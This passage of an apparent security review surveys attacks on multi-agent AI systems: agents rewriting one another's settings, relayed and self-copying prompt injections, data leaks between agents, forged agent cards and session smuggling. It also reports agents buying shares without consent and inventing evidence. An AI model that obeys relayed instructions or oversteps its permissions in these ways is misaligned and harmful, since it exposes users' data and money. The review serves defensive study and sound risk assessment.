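Vendors had already dealt with the simpler problem of an agent weakening its own settings. In a short commentary also titled *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Willison (2025) points out that running several agents together reopens the vulnerability. Six months later, Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found that this was still true of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each generally refused to weaken its own settings but would rewrite the other's. Codex also ran in a sandbox, which limits the files a program can change. The sandbox protected Codex's own settings but treated Claude Code's as ordinary project files.

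Kaplan adds that either agent tended to recognise the plan as suspicious if it saw the whole plan in one place. In a project with two agents, each may see only a harmless-looking part. He learned of Rehberger's work only after writing up his own, so his result is an independent confirmation on a different pair of products.

Whether these cases pass the removal test depends on how well the vendor has protected the first agent. If an injected Copilot can already run the attacker's code, Claude Code only gives the attacker a second foothold. If Copilot can't loosen its own restrictions, the attack needs Claude Code. As vendors make it harder for each agent to loosen its own restrictions, more of the remaining risk will come from the other agents in the folder.

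### Was Pillar's case the first?

Pillar presents the adk-python case as the first practical agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production environment. The main challenge to that claim is AppOmni's ServiceNow finding, which was public nine months earlier. It also used one agent to reach a more powerful one, with a commercial product's standard agents and default settings.

Neither team attacked a system that somebody relied on. Costello used agents he had deployed himself, and Lisichkin tested the first handoff in a copy of the repository. In the adk-python case, however, a named organisation was running a vulnerable setup at the time. On the real repository, adk-bot was commenting on strangers' pull requests, and on 4 June it opened one itself. AppOmni showed that customers with certain settings would be exposed, but it did not identify any.

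The Bedrock study doesn't undermine Pillar's claim to be first, whichever came first, because its target was a training sample. Rehberger's demonstration is harder to dismiss, since it used two widely available products almost a year before Pillar's report. Pillar could reply that two assistants that happen to share a folder were not designed as a single system. Its claim is defensible if it means the first publicly documented case in a particular organisation's working system, but too broad if it covers the whole class of attack.

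### Laboratory tests of control-flow hijacking

Researchers had built similar chains in the lab before any of these cases. In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues showed that hostile content could take over a multi-agent system's control flow, which determines which agent acts next and on what task. Their attacks could run malicious code on the user's machine or extract data. The security company Trail of Bits rebuilt the system they attacked using Google's Agent Development Kit, the software in the adk-python repository.

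Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) describes the basic attack. A user asks for a summary of a web page. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, gives the task to an agent that browses the web. Text on the page leads the browsing agent to hand work to an agent that runs code, which then runs the attacker's program. Triedman and colleagues' attacks succeeded even when the individual agents had strong defences against injection or recognised the text as unsafe. One possible explanation is that an agent can decline to act on a malicious page but still report its contents to another agent, which may then treat the report as work to do.

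Some of Trail of Bits' other demonstrations are relevant to the shop's case file. In one, a web page made the browsing agent save a false user preference, and the attack took effect only when the agent later visited another page. In another, the agents could start one another in a loop, so code from one page set up the next stage of the attack. Trail of Bits also added a model to screen web content for attacks, then bypassed it by delivering the injection through a route the model did not cover. These are worked examples without success rates.

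Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, measured how often a similar chain succeeds. They built a system for querying staff records, with an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends email. A public table held names and departments, and a private one held social security numbers. The database agent could not read the private table or learn that it existed unless the user had the right privileges. The attacker lacked those privileges but could place text in the public table.

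The attack began when a privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department an employee worked in. The database agent read the attacker's text along with the answer, retrieved the social security numbers, and told the orchestrator to have them emailed to an outside address. The researchers counted a success only if the right numbers reached the right address. They tried ten injections, each written with and without knowledge of the database's structure. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, and ran every combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model.

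GPT-4.1 mini leaked the data about once in 4 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked once in 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Hiding the database's structure from the attacker helped only a little.

The researchers also ran a single-agent comparison, which most studies lack. They removed the orchestrator and the email agent, so that the user spoke directly to the database agent, and changed the attacker's goal to copying the private data into the public table. They then put the orchestrator back and repeated the attack with the same goal. The average number of questions per successful attack, for injections written without knowledge of the database, was as follows:

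| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 to 42 | 8 to 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167 to 250 | 42 to 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 to 39 | 24 to 62 |
| o4-mini | 250 to no success | 225 to 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no success | 78 to 500 |

The ranges cover the three database sizes, and a lower number means an easier attack. Adding an orchestrator made the attack roughly three to five times easier against GPT-4.1 and made it possible against Claude Sonnet 4, but made it slightly harder against Gemini. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the orchestrator amplified the attack for some models but not others. The larger numbers are based on very few successes (250 means about two in 500 runs), so the small differences mean little. But the comparison shows that a vendor's test of a model working alone does not reliably predict how it will behave in a group.

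Naik and colleagues then mixed two models in the full system, including the email agent. Claude Sonnet 4 had resisted every attack when it ran all the agents in that system. When it ran only the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents below it, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the malicious instruction, and the paraphrase gave Claude no direct sign that anything was wrong. A company that uses a cheap model to read tickets and its best model to supervise could have the same problem.

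Even rare successes may matter. The researchers point out that a rate of one in 500 could produce a leak within five days at a company of 100 people. This assumes that each person asks one question a day and that every question brings up the poisoned record. The chance of at least one leak in five days is then 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only one question in ten brings up the record, it would take about 50 days to reach the same chance. The models are more than a year old, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. But the newer tests by He and colleagues, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, suggest that better models have not removed the underlying weakness.

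### Confidential data in the messages between agents

In a relayed injection, instructions travel from a less privileged agent to a more privileged one. Confidential data can travel in the opposite direction, and an attacker who controls the less privileged agent may only have to wait for it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much data agents share with one another unnecessarily. It describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, although the appointment confirmation it gave its user contained no confidential data.

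The study used 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each with a store of confidential fields and a list of those the task required. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 4,979 valid runs. Dividing the work among agents reduced the leak rate in final answers from 43.2% to 27.2%. But messages between agents leaked in 68.8% of cases, and shared memory in 46.7%. The rate for a leak in any of the three places was 68.9%. An audit of final answers alone would have missed leaks in 41.7% of runs, or about three in five of the runs that leaked.

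El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak whenever confidential data appears where their rules do not permit it, whether or not anyone steals it. They describe this as a proxy for possible harm. They say that a task may justify sharing a field internally, but their working definition treats all the protected data in internal messages as unauthorised, so some of the 68.8% may be sharing that a real company would accept. The models are also older than those in OMNI-LEAK.

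The finding is still relevant to what an injection can reach. Suppose the shop's support agent asks for an order's delivery date and the retrieval agent replies with the customer's full record, including the address. An injection in a ticket could then make the support agent reveal an address it never needed to see. The shop's permissions would show that the support agent has no access to addresses, and its log of replies to customers would show no leaked addresses before the day of the attack.

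### The grade

Relayed injection gets a grade of 3 and is marked "worked". Either the first adk-python report, which used a copy of a live configuration, or the ServiceNow finding, which used a commercial product, would be enough for that grade. The ServiceNow test also had what Baek and colleagues call system impact, because confidential text ended up where the attacker could read it. Attacks in which one agent changes another's settings also get a 3, based on two independent demonstrations on real products. The Bedrock study, the control-flow demonstrations and OMNI-LEAK remain at 2. AgentLeak's main result gets no grade because it concerns over-sharing, which does not require an attacker.

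The closest thing to evidence for a grade of 4 is a log that Lisichkin sent to Google, which lists other people's injection attempts on the adk-python repository. At least one attempt came from a researcher. No public evidence shows that the others were hostile, or that any of them was meant to reach the privileged agents. A confirmed criminal attack on a code repository would raise the grade only if the attacker had needed one agent to reach another.

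## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

A relayed injection targets a particular agent and can stop there. A self-copying instruction also makes each agent that reads it pass it on, so one poisoned message can reach agents the attacker doesn't know about. Researchers have made such instructions spread through widely used agent software and a live network inside Microsoft. There is no public confirmation that a hostile attacker has done the same.

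### What the instruction needs

Suppose a ticket tells the shop's support agent to carry out a harmful task and to include the ticket's full text in every message it writes afterwards. Nothing happens unless the support agent obeys. To spread, the instructions must also reach other agents, which they can because the support agent writes to the retrieval and billing agents and asks a delivery company's agent to trace parcels. Those messages must also include the instruction to copy the ticket. If the support agent summarises the ticket and leaves that instruction out, the next agent may still do the harmful task, but the spread stops there.

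Whether an instruction survives also depends on where it is stored. An instruction that exists only in a conversation disappears when the conversation ends, but one saved in the shared case file can still reach other agents later. If it gets into an agent's own settings, the agent reads it again every time it starts.

Copying helps an attacker little inside the shop, where one relayed message can already reach all three agents. It helps more where agents with many different owners talk to one another, because the attacker no longer has to contact each agent.

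### When it spreads and when it dies out

How far an instruction spreads depends on how many further agents each compromised agent compromises in turn. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. For agents, a simple version is:

R = contacts per compromised agent × probability that a contact is compromised

In an invented example, each compromised agent passes the instruction to 10 others, and each of those has a 5% chance of obeying it and passing it on. Each compromised agent then compromises 0.5 others on average, so R is 0.5. Starting from one agent, later rounds add an average of 0.5 agents, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of two including the first. If the chance is 20%, R is 2 and the average number of new cases doubles each round, so the tenth round alone would add about 1,000 agents. Even then, about 16% of outbreaks that start from a single agent would die out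 by chance.

Limiting how many others each agent can contact can bring R below 1. If each contact has a 20% chance of passing on the instructions, any cap below five is enough. With a cap of four, R is 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches five on average, including the first. An R below 1 prevents runaway growth, but an outbreak can still be large if the attacker compromises many agents directly. If the attacker starts with 100 agents and R is 0.5, the expected total is 200.

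The cap also has to cover the whole time an agent stays compromised. If an agent makes ten contacts a day and each has a 5% chance of passing on the instruction, R is 0.5 if someone cleans the agent after one day. If the instruction stays in the agent's settings for four days and every contact is new, R is 2. A daily limit may therefore slow the spread of a persistent instruction without stopping it.

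The formula can mislead in other ways. It counts every contact as a new agent, but six agents that message only one another soon run out of others to compromise. It also uses the average number of contacts, which hides uneven networks. Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with 99 agents that never contact each other. The average agent has about two contacts, so at 20% the formula gives an R of 0.4 and predicts that the instruction will die out. But if the instruction reaches the coordinator, it will compromise about 20 more agents in one step. The formula also leaves out shared memory. A cleaned agent can pick up the instruction again from an old case file, even if no compromised agent is left to send it.

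### The early experiments

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, a worm named after the one that spread across the internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that look up old messages when drafting a reply. A poisoned email made the assistant copy the attacker's text into its reply, which carried the text to the recipient's assistant. The team tested the attack on three models and used it to send spam and extract personal data. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that the attack stops once the assistant no longer retrieves the poisoned email, and that the attacker never gains lasting control of the assistant.

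Agent Smith (Gu and colleagues, also 2024) used an image instead of text. The researchers simulated up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs and kept images in memory. One altered image in one agent's memory spread exponentially and compromised almost all of them. All the agents ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, and the researchers designed the image for it. The result shows how fast an instruction can spread when it works on nearly every agent, but a real network runs many models.

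In *Prompt Infection*, published later that year, Lee and Tiwari made text instructions copy themselves between agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Agents with different tools could then each do part of a data theft. All three experiments used systems the researchers built for the purpose, and the models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### AgentWorm and the settings file

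Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging apps. The project's telemetry showed more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Each time an OpenClaw agent starts, it reads a set of text files, including one that lists its working rules. The agent can edit these files, and it trusts them fully without checking who wrote them.

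In a shared chat, an already compromised agent suggested that a newcomer change its rules. The newcomer added the attacker's text to them, which gave a stranger's message the authority of the owner's settings. The next time the newcomer started, it ran the attacker's task, and it passed the text on whenever it posted in a shared channel.

The researchers tested three routes (a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace and a direct message), three harmful tasks and five models. They ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the text got into the settings, the harmful task ran after a restart, and the agent passed the text on. The compromised agent could try up to three times, with up to eight turns of conversation each time. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. The add-on route succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55% for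 direct messages and 51% for web pages.

| Model | Success at first attempt | Success within three attempts | Agent passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

The last column is higher because an agent could pass the text on without running the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 in particular often saved the attacker's text but refused to run the command in it. Such an agent seems to its owner to be working normally but still spreads the instruction to other agents.

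Zhang and colleagues estimate R by multiplying the success rate by an assumed five contacts, which gives 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. Their choice of success rate is also an assumption, because spreading doesn't require the harmful task to run. With the rate in the last column, Kimi's R rises to about 2.8. If each compromised agent tried only once per contact, the rate in the first column would give an R of 1.1. The experiment therefore supports an R above 1 only for agents that meet several new, similarly exposed agents and have time to persuade them.

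The paper also includes curves, calculated from the same assumptions, in which the worm spreads through 40,000 agents and levels off with at least 95% of them infected. The largest spread anyone observed was a chain of five hops, the most the tests allowed. In 90 chains, the add-on route averaged 4.8 hops and the web page 4.1, because each agent pointed the next to the same unchanged file. Direct messages averaged 3.0 because each agent had to write the text out again, and the wording became vaguer and less commanding along the way.

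Persistence was the most consistent result. In all 90 further trials, the attacker's text was still in the settings after five restarts, and no agent had noticed and removed it. The task ran after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

When the researchers restricted the commands an agent could run, the harmful tasks stopped, but agents still passed the text on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction. When they ran the agent's tools in a sandbox that discarded changes to the settings, the worm could not establish itself. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configurations that the team found on GitHub had the sandbox turned on. That is a reason for concern, but it isn't an estimate for all 40,000 copies, because only 14 of the collected files came from active deployments and people who publish their settings may not be typical.

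The tests ran OpenClaw unmodified and with its default settings, but the researchers simulated the chat channels and planted the first infection themselves. They expect it to spread more slowly in practice, because other messages would compete for an agent's attention and people might notice odd requests. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Agent programs other than OpenClaw have the same weakness. An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program that scans add-ons for harmful commands and loads them only when needed. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that an instruction spread over several hops in three more open-source frameworks, which it does not name. There too, the instruction stayed in files that agents later reread, and it spread through shared messaging channels.

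Some sources mention ClawWorm, which appears to be an earlier name for AgentWorm, so a defender should count the two as one piece of evidence.

### Microsoft's network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. They posted in a forum, exchanged private messages and traded goods, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They already had weeks of shared history when the tests took place.

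The researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a relay game, with instructions to send back its owner's private wallet data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed its owner's data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. By then the attack had used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners would have had to pay for.

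Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so R could not exceed 1. The message still reached every agent in a small group, and the repeat visits added wasted money to the data theft. Six successes out of six is also a small sample. If each agent had only a 61% chance of complying, six successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20.

The agents passed the relay message on as they read it, so it did not have to change any agent's settings. A sandbox like the one that stopped AgentWorm might not have stopped it. Protecting settings keeps an instruction from persisting in them, but an instruction can spread before anyone restarts an agent.

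False claims spread on the platform as well. The researchers got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented evidence. Nobody had told most of the 42 to repeat the claim, so a claim can spread without an instruction to copy it if agents respond to whatever is popular.

A few agents slowed the attacks. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, though its owner had only told it to protect private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had previously worked. In terms of the formula, the warnings lowered the chance that a contact would obey.

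Microsoft Research gives no figures for this effect and had no comparison group without warnings, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings helped. The defence also relies on agents adopting what their peers write, which is the same habit the attacks exploit. The false claim about the suspicious agent was itself a warning, and an attacker who can post on the forum could write another to turn agents against a harmless peer.

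### Good and bad behaviour in *Agents of Chaos*

The February 2026 study *Agents of Chaos* (not the review of the same name) shows a slower way for instructions to spread between agents, through memory. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six OpenClaw agents, which had email accounts and shared Discord chat servers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

A researcher who did not own the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He later added invented holidays on which agents should behave in certain ways, and a list of banned members. When someone prompted Ash to check the document, it removed people from the server and tried to talk other agents into shutting down. Checking the text when Ash first saved the link would not have caught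 the harmful parts, because the researcher added them later.

Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained what the document was for. Nobody had told it to, in the chat or in the constitution. This is close to a self-copying instruction, but the study does not show Jarvis obeying the document or passing it on. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, the model that resisted AgentWorm best, so a model's resistance to one form of the attack may not predict its resistance to another.

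A direct attempt to start a worm failed. A researcher asked an agent to post an official-looking notice on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The notice contained encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the text, recognised the attempt to steal data and refused. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image, and it resisted more than 14 variations on fake system commands. In other tests, agents refused to forge an email sender's address or to edit stored emails directly.

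Agents also warned one another. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, for similar access to files. Doug refused and Mira complied. After their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work, and Doug told Mira that the requests looked like manipulation. Mira agreed to stop. Earlier, Doug had taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two had adapted the method to Mira's machine. Useful and harmful instructions travel through the same channel, so blocking all instructions between agents would also have blocked these exchanges.

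The refusals are encouraging, but the study describes single cases and doesn't measure how often agents refuse. It also cautions that a failed attempt does not prove an attack impossible. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded by opening a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempts.

### Injections on Moltbook

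Moltbook is the obvious place to look for self-copying instructions outside the laboratory, because its members are agents that read and answer one another's posts. It opened to the public in January 2026, and many of its agents run on OpenClaw.

*When Agents Talk*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the network's first weeks. The model labelled 18.28% of them harmful, but most of these were insulting or manipulative. It labelled only 3,378 posts (1.48%) "malicious", a class that included financial scams and attempts to steal passwords as well as prompt injections.

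The clearest injection campaign was on 31 January. Two accounts, probably controlled by one person, published 1,884 posts containing text disguised as system instructions, which told agents to upvote posts and follow accounts. More than 1,000 of the posts appeared in a single minute. Most of the campaign's posts probably fall outside the "malicious" class, because the largest group of similar posts in that class contains only about 200, so the 1.48% figure is not an upper limit on injections.

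These numbers count posts, and 10a Labs says it did not try to measure whether the posts compromised any agent. Even a copy of an injection under another account's name would not prove that an agent had been compromised, because people can post through agents' accounts. To show that an instruction had spread, someone would need a record of an agent reading it, obeying it and passing it to another agent that also obeyed. The January campaign, as 10a Labs describes it, did not ask agents to copy it. Upvotes might have brought a post more readers, but nobody has shown that they did.

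Agents on Moltbook follow some outside instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.3 million posts, explains that an OpenClaw agent with the Moltbook add-on fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carries it out. When Moltbook changed a fixed limit or a step in the checklist, the agents' behaviour changed at once. They ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist.

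That is good evidence that agents follow Moltbook's own instructions, but not that they follow instructions in strangers' posts. Whoever controlled the checklist would be a larger danger than any single post, because they could instruct every agent that fetches it without the instructions having to be copied from agent to agent.

The same study gives some reason to doubt that instructions would spread far through conversation. In 85.6% of discussions, no reply received a reply of its own, and 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. But agents may read far more than they answer, and the posts don't show who read them. Nobody can calculate R for Moltbook, because the number of readers and the share that obeyed are unknown.

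### Software worms and the grade

Reports of "AI worms" can also refer to ordinary malicious software. CleverHans, a research group, describes a worm that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new machine, then uses that machine's computing power or network connections to attack others. The model in this worm is part of the attacker's program, whereas a self-copying instruction is only text that the victims' own agents copy. A real attack with this worm would be serious, but it would not be evidence that agents obey and repeat one another's messages.

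Self-copying instructions get a grade of 3 ("worked"). Microsoft's test is enough to support this grade, because it ran on a live platform and five other agents disclosed private data after the attacker had messaged only one. Cutting the links between agents would have prevented those five disclosures, so they also pass the removal test. AgentWorm adds more trials and shows that the instructions can last, though it used simulated channels. Morris II, Agent Smith and Prompt Infection remain at 2.

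The January campaign on Moltbook could count as a grade 4 attempt at ordinary prompt injection, though its success is "unknown". It doesn't raise the grade for self-copying instructions, because the posts came directly from the attacker's accounts and contained no instruction for agents to pass them on.

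## False identities, altered messages and weak protocols

In most of the attacks so far, an honest agent reads hostile text and acts on it. An attacker can also pose as an agent, run one that other agents consult, or change the messages between two honest agents. A2A and MCP offer some protection, but developers have to switch much of it on. The evidence for these attacks comes almost entirely from small test systems.

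### One A2A exchange from start to finish

Suppose the shop's support agent wants to ask a delivery company's agent to trace a parcel. It first has to find that agent's card, either at a standard location on the company's website or in a registry. Cybersecurity Notes' *A2A*, a summary of the specification, includes a check of the server's security certificate. The certificate shows that the support agent has reached the right domain, but not that an honest company owns it, so the shop has to decide which domains and registries to trust. An attacker can supply a different card by adding a false agent to a registry or tampering with the systems that direct web traffic.

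The support agent then reads the card. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must include the agent's name, description, skills and address, while security requirements and signatures are optional. If the card is signed, the shop can check who published it and whether it has changed since it was signed, using a standard method listed in the A2A Protocol project's notes on version 1.0. The shop cannot check the description against the delivery agent's internal workings, because A2A allows agents to keep those private.

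That check happens only if both companies opt in. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes signing and verifying a card as separate options that developers must turn on. If the shop doesn't verify cards, an attacker who substitutes a fake can send the shop's requests to another host, remove a login requirement or claim skills that the real agent lacks. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that a valid signature identifies the signer but does not prove the agent is safe. A fraudster can sign a card too, so the shop needs its own list of acceptable signers.

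Next, the support agent assigns the task and sends a credential with the request, such as a temporary access token. The delivery agent should check this credential every time. A2A does not issue credentials. SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security* explains that A2A also leaves each company to decide what a caller may do. The delivery company could identify the shop and still let it trace a stranger's parcel. The message doesn't identify the customer who wrote the ticket, so unless the token does, the delivery company knows only that the shop is asking. An attacker who steals the token can make requests as the shop.

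If the delivery agent needs more information, such as a postcode, it marks the task as waiting for input, and the support agent replies under the same task number. The certificate and token can show that the same two parties are still talking, but not whether a question relates to the parcel, so a dishonest delivery agent can ask for unrelated information.

Finally, the delivery agent returns a result, which for a long task it may send to an address that the shop registered in advance. Tyk's *A2A security* warns that this route needs its own authentication. Without it, an outsider who learned the address could submit a false result. Authentication would confirm only who sent the result, so if the delivery agent itself falsely reported a parcel as lost, the billing agent might still refund the customer.

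### What the new MCP specification changes

The shop's retrieval agent uses MCP to query the order system. The MCP specification dated 28 July 2026 removes several older weaknesses. It requires OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), which was published a month before the release.

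Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri explain in *The New MCP Specification*, also written before the final release, that the specification ends protocol-level session hijacking and stops servers from sending unsolicited prompts, such as questions to the retrieval agent that nobody requested. A2A must still let a remote agent ask questions, because the agent may be unable to finish the task without an answer.

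In the new design, the server no longer keeps a record of each session, so the client may have to hold information about unfinished work and send it back. An attacker who changes that information could take over the work or reach someone else's data. SC Media also reports that a request's header can disagree with its body. A security gateway that checks only the header might approve a harmless request while the server carries out a different one.

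These are design warnings, not reports of attacks. The US National Security Agency made a similar point in May. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the agency sees implicit trust between components as a problem for the whole system, which patching one component at a time cannot fix.

### False agent cards

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a simple test of what happens if an agent lies about its skills. A security consultant built a host agent, which chooses other agents to answer a user's questions, and four dummy agents on his own computer. One dummy agent converted currencies. Another, the rogue agent, claimed on its card that it could do everything well and that the host should always choose it. When he asked for the value of a pound in dollars, the host identified the currency agent as the most appropriate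 in its reasoning but chose the rogue agent.

The consultant reports only one question, and the dummy agents returned fixed replies, so the test shows that a false description can win an agent the task, but not how often. The result is also early, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate How MCP Prompt Injection Can Be Used for Both Attack* (2025) covered it in April, the month Google announced A2A.

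The attacker must first get an agent onto the host's list or break into one already there. The false card then brings the rogue agent tasks meant for others. It can keep the users' data or return false answers, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate. A signature may not help if the attacker has taken over a legitimate agent and its signing key.

A card can also contain a prompt injection. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes an attack in which the host treats text in a card as an instruction and sends a user's data to the attacker. If the host reads every card before choosing an agent, the attack could work even when the hostile agent isn't chosen.

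### Session smuggling

In 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated session smuggling, its name for a technique in which a dishonest agent misuses a continuing conversation with another agent. Its researchers built a financial assistant that could look up a customer's investments and buy shares, and a malicious research assistant that the financial assistant consulted for market news. They used Google's Agent Development Kit and the A2A protocol (Underhill, 2025, *When AI Agents Go Rogue*).

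In the first test, the research assistant answered a request for news with a series of apparently harmless questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the customer's earlier conversation. In the second test, the research assistant supplied the requested news but also covertly instructed the financial assistant to buy shares. The financial assistant bought ten without the customer's consent. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the customer only the news, although the developer's view showed the exchanges between the assistants.

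The attacker must either control a remote agent that the victim already consults or persuade the victim to connect to one that the attacker controls. To make the financial assistant buy shares, the attacker also needed to know which tools the assistant had. The attacker could learn this from public documentation or through the questions in the first test.

The attack passes the removal test, because cutting the link to the research assistant would have stopped both the disclosure and the purchase. Unit 42 argues that a hostile agent is more dangerous than a hostile document because it can adapt to the victim's replies. That is plausible, but the researchers give no success rates and did not compare the conversation with a single malicious reply, so it is less clear how much the conversation contributed.

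They found no vulnerability in A2A itself, and say the same technique could work over any protocol that keeps track of earlier messages. The risk is lower where one administrator controls all the agents. This attack is therefore more likely on the shop's link to the delivery company than on the links between its own three agents.

Unit 42 said it had not seen session smuggling used in real attacks, and Underhill wrote on 3 November 2025 that nobody had reported active use. Both statements are almost a year old, so they don't rule out use in 2026. A victim could easily miss the attack because the requested answer still arrives.

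### Intercepted and altered messages

An attacker who wants to change messages between the shop and the delivery company has to get past the encryption on their connection. One way is to control a gateway that decrypts and forwards the messages. Another is to control an agent that legitimately relays them.

The card signatures in A2A 1.0 do not cover this problem. Messages rely on the security of the connection and the credentials sent with them. If a gateway changes the parcel number before forwarding a request, the delivery company may still receive a valid credential over an encrypted connection. A signature on each message could expose the change, though the shop would have to justify adding it. It would not expose a false statement that an agent signs with its own valid key.

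The direct evidence comes from laboratory studies, such as the one described earlier in which altered messages changed agents' answers to a multiple-choice test. The attacker in that study controlled the messages from the start, so the result does not show how anyone would gain that control on a well-protected network.

LevelBlue's false card led the host to send its request to the rogue agent, so the attacker had no encryption to break. Someone who wants to read the shop's messages may therefore find it easier to become a recipient than to intercept them.

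### What A2ASecBench tested

In *A2ASecBench*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of A2A so far. They adapted official A2A sample code to build systems for travel, healthcare and finance. In each, a host agent delegated work to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The benchmark contains 1,800 tasks, 300 of them harmless.

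They tested six attacks, then repeated four of them with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a filter placed between the user and the system. The ranges cover the three domains.

| Attack | What counted as success | Success rate | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False card | An agent chose a lookalike card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Hidden abilities | The system failed to notice that an agent's behaviour did not match its card | 100% | Not tested |
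| Unfinished tasks | A flood of tasks waiting for more information disrupted the service | 100% | 85–91% |
| Endless loop | Agents sent work back and forth without finishing | 100% | 66–73% |
| Internal address | An agent fetched a forbidden address and returned a marker | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script in a result | A file containing a script and a marker reached the client | 100% | 91–94% |

The false-card result is an average over several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4. It is less alarming than it looks, because the models did slightly better than random guessing would have. Li and colleagues describe a choice between one genuine card and ten lookalikes, so guessing would be wrong about 91% of the time. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 76% of the time with three lookalikes and 95% with seven, compared with 75% and 88% if the model had guessed.

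The lookalikes differed from the genuine card in small details, such as one letter from another alphabet or a slightly different version number. The card template had no signature field. The test shows that a model can't reliably pick out the genuine card from near-identical unsigned ones. That is a good reason to verify signatures with ordinary software, but the percentages don't predict how often a fraudster with one false card would succeed.

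Some of the 100% results also need careful interpretation. In the script test, the attack counted as a success when the marked file reached the client, whether or not the script ran in anyone's browser. In the hidden-abilities test, one agent deliberately returned invented data, and the system's score on harmless tasks fell by between 0.17 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fall is to be expected when one agent stops doing its job, but it shows that the other agents failed to compensate.

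The attacks also differ on the removal test. The endless loop passes, because it needs agents that can send work to one another. In the travel system, a user could start one by asking for a hotel that suits the flight and a flight that suits the hotel, and telling the agents to keep revising until both were perfect. The script attack passes too, because a hostile remote agent supplies the file. The internal-address attack exploits an agent that will fetch any address, and that flaw would remain if the user contacted the agent directly. A flood of unfinished tasks could also overwhelm an agent working alone. Li and colleagues did not run single-agent versions, so it is unclear how much the other agents contribute to these last two attacks.

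The attacks worked on more than one set of sample code. Li and colleagues were able to reproduce three of them in LangGraph, another framework for building agents, and those three succeeded every time. All six worked at least 98% of the time with the Agent Network Protocol, an alternative to A2A. But the researchers built the systems they attacked. They list ten commercial products that supported A2A in November 2025 but report no tests on them, so their conclusion that current A2A deployments lack robust safeguards goes further than the evidence.

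Li and colleagues blame the protocol's design for many of these failures. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, which thanks a coordination team from Google, instead attributes the main risks to how companies implement and use A2A. These views overlap, because companies can add the missing checks, but some will leave them out as long as they are optional.

### Protocol pivoting

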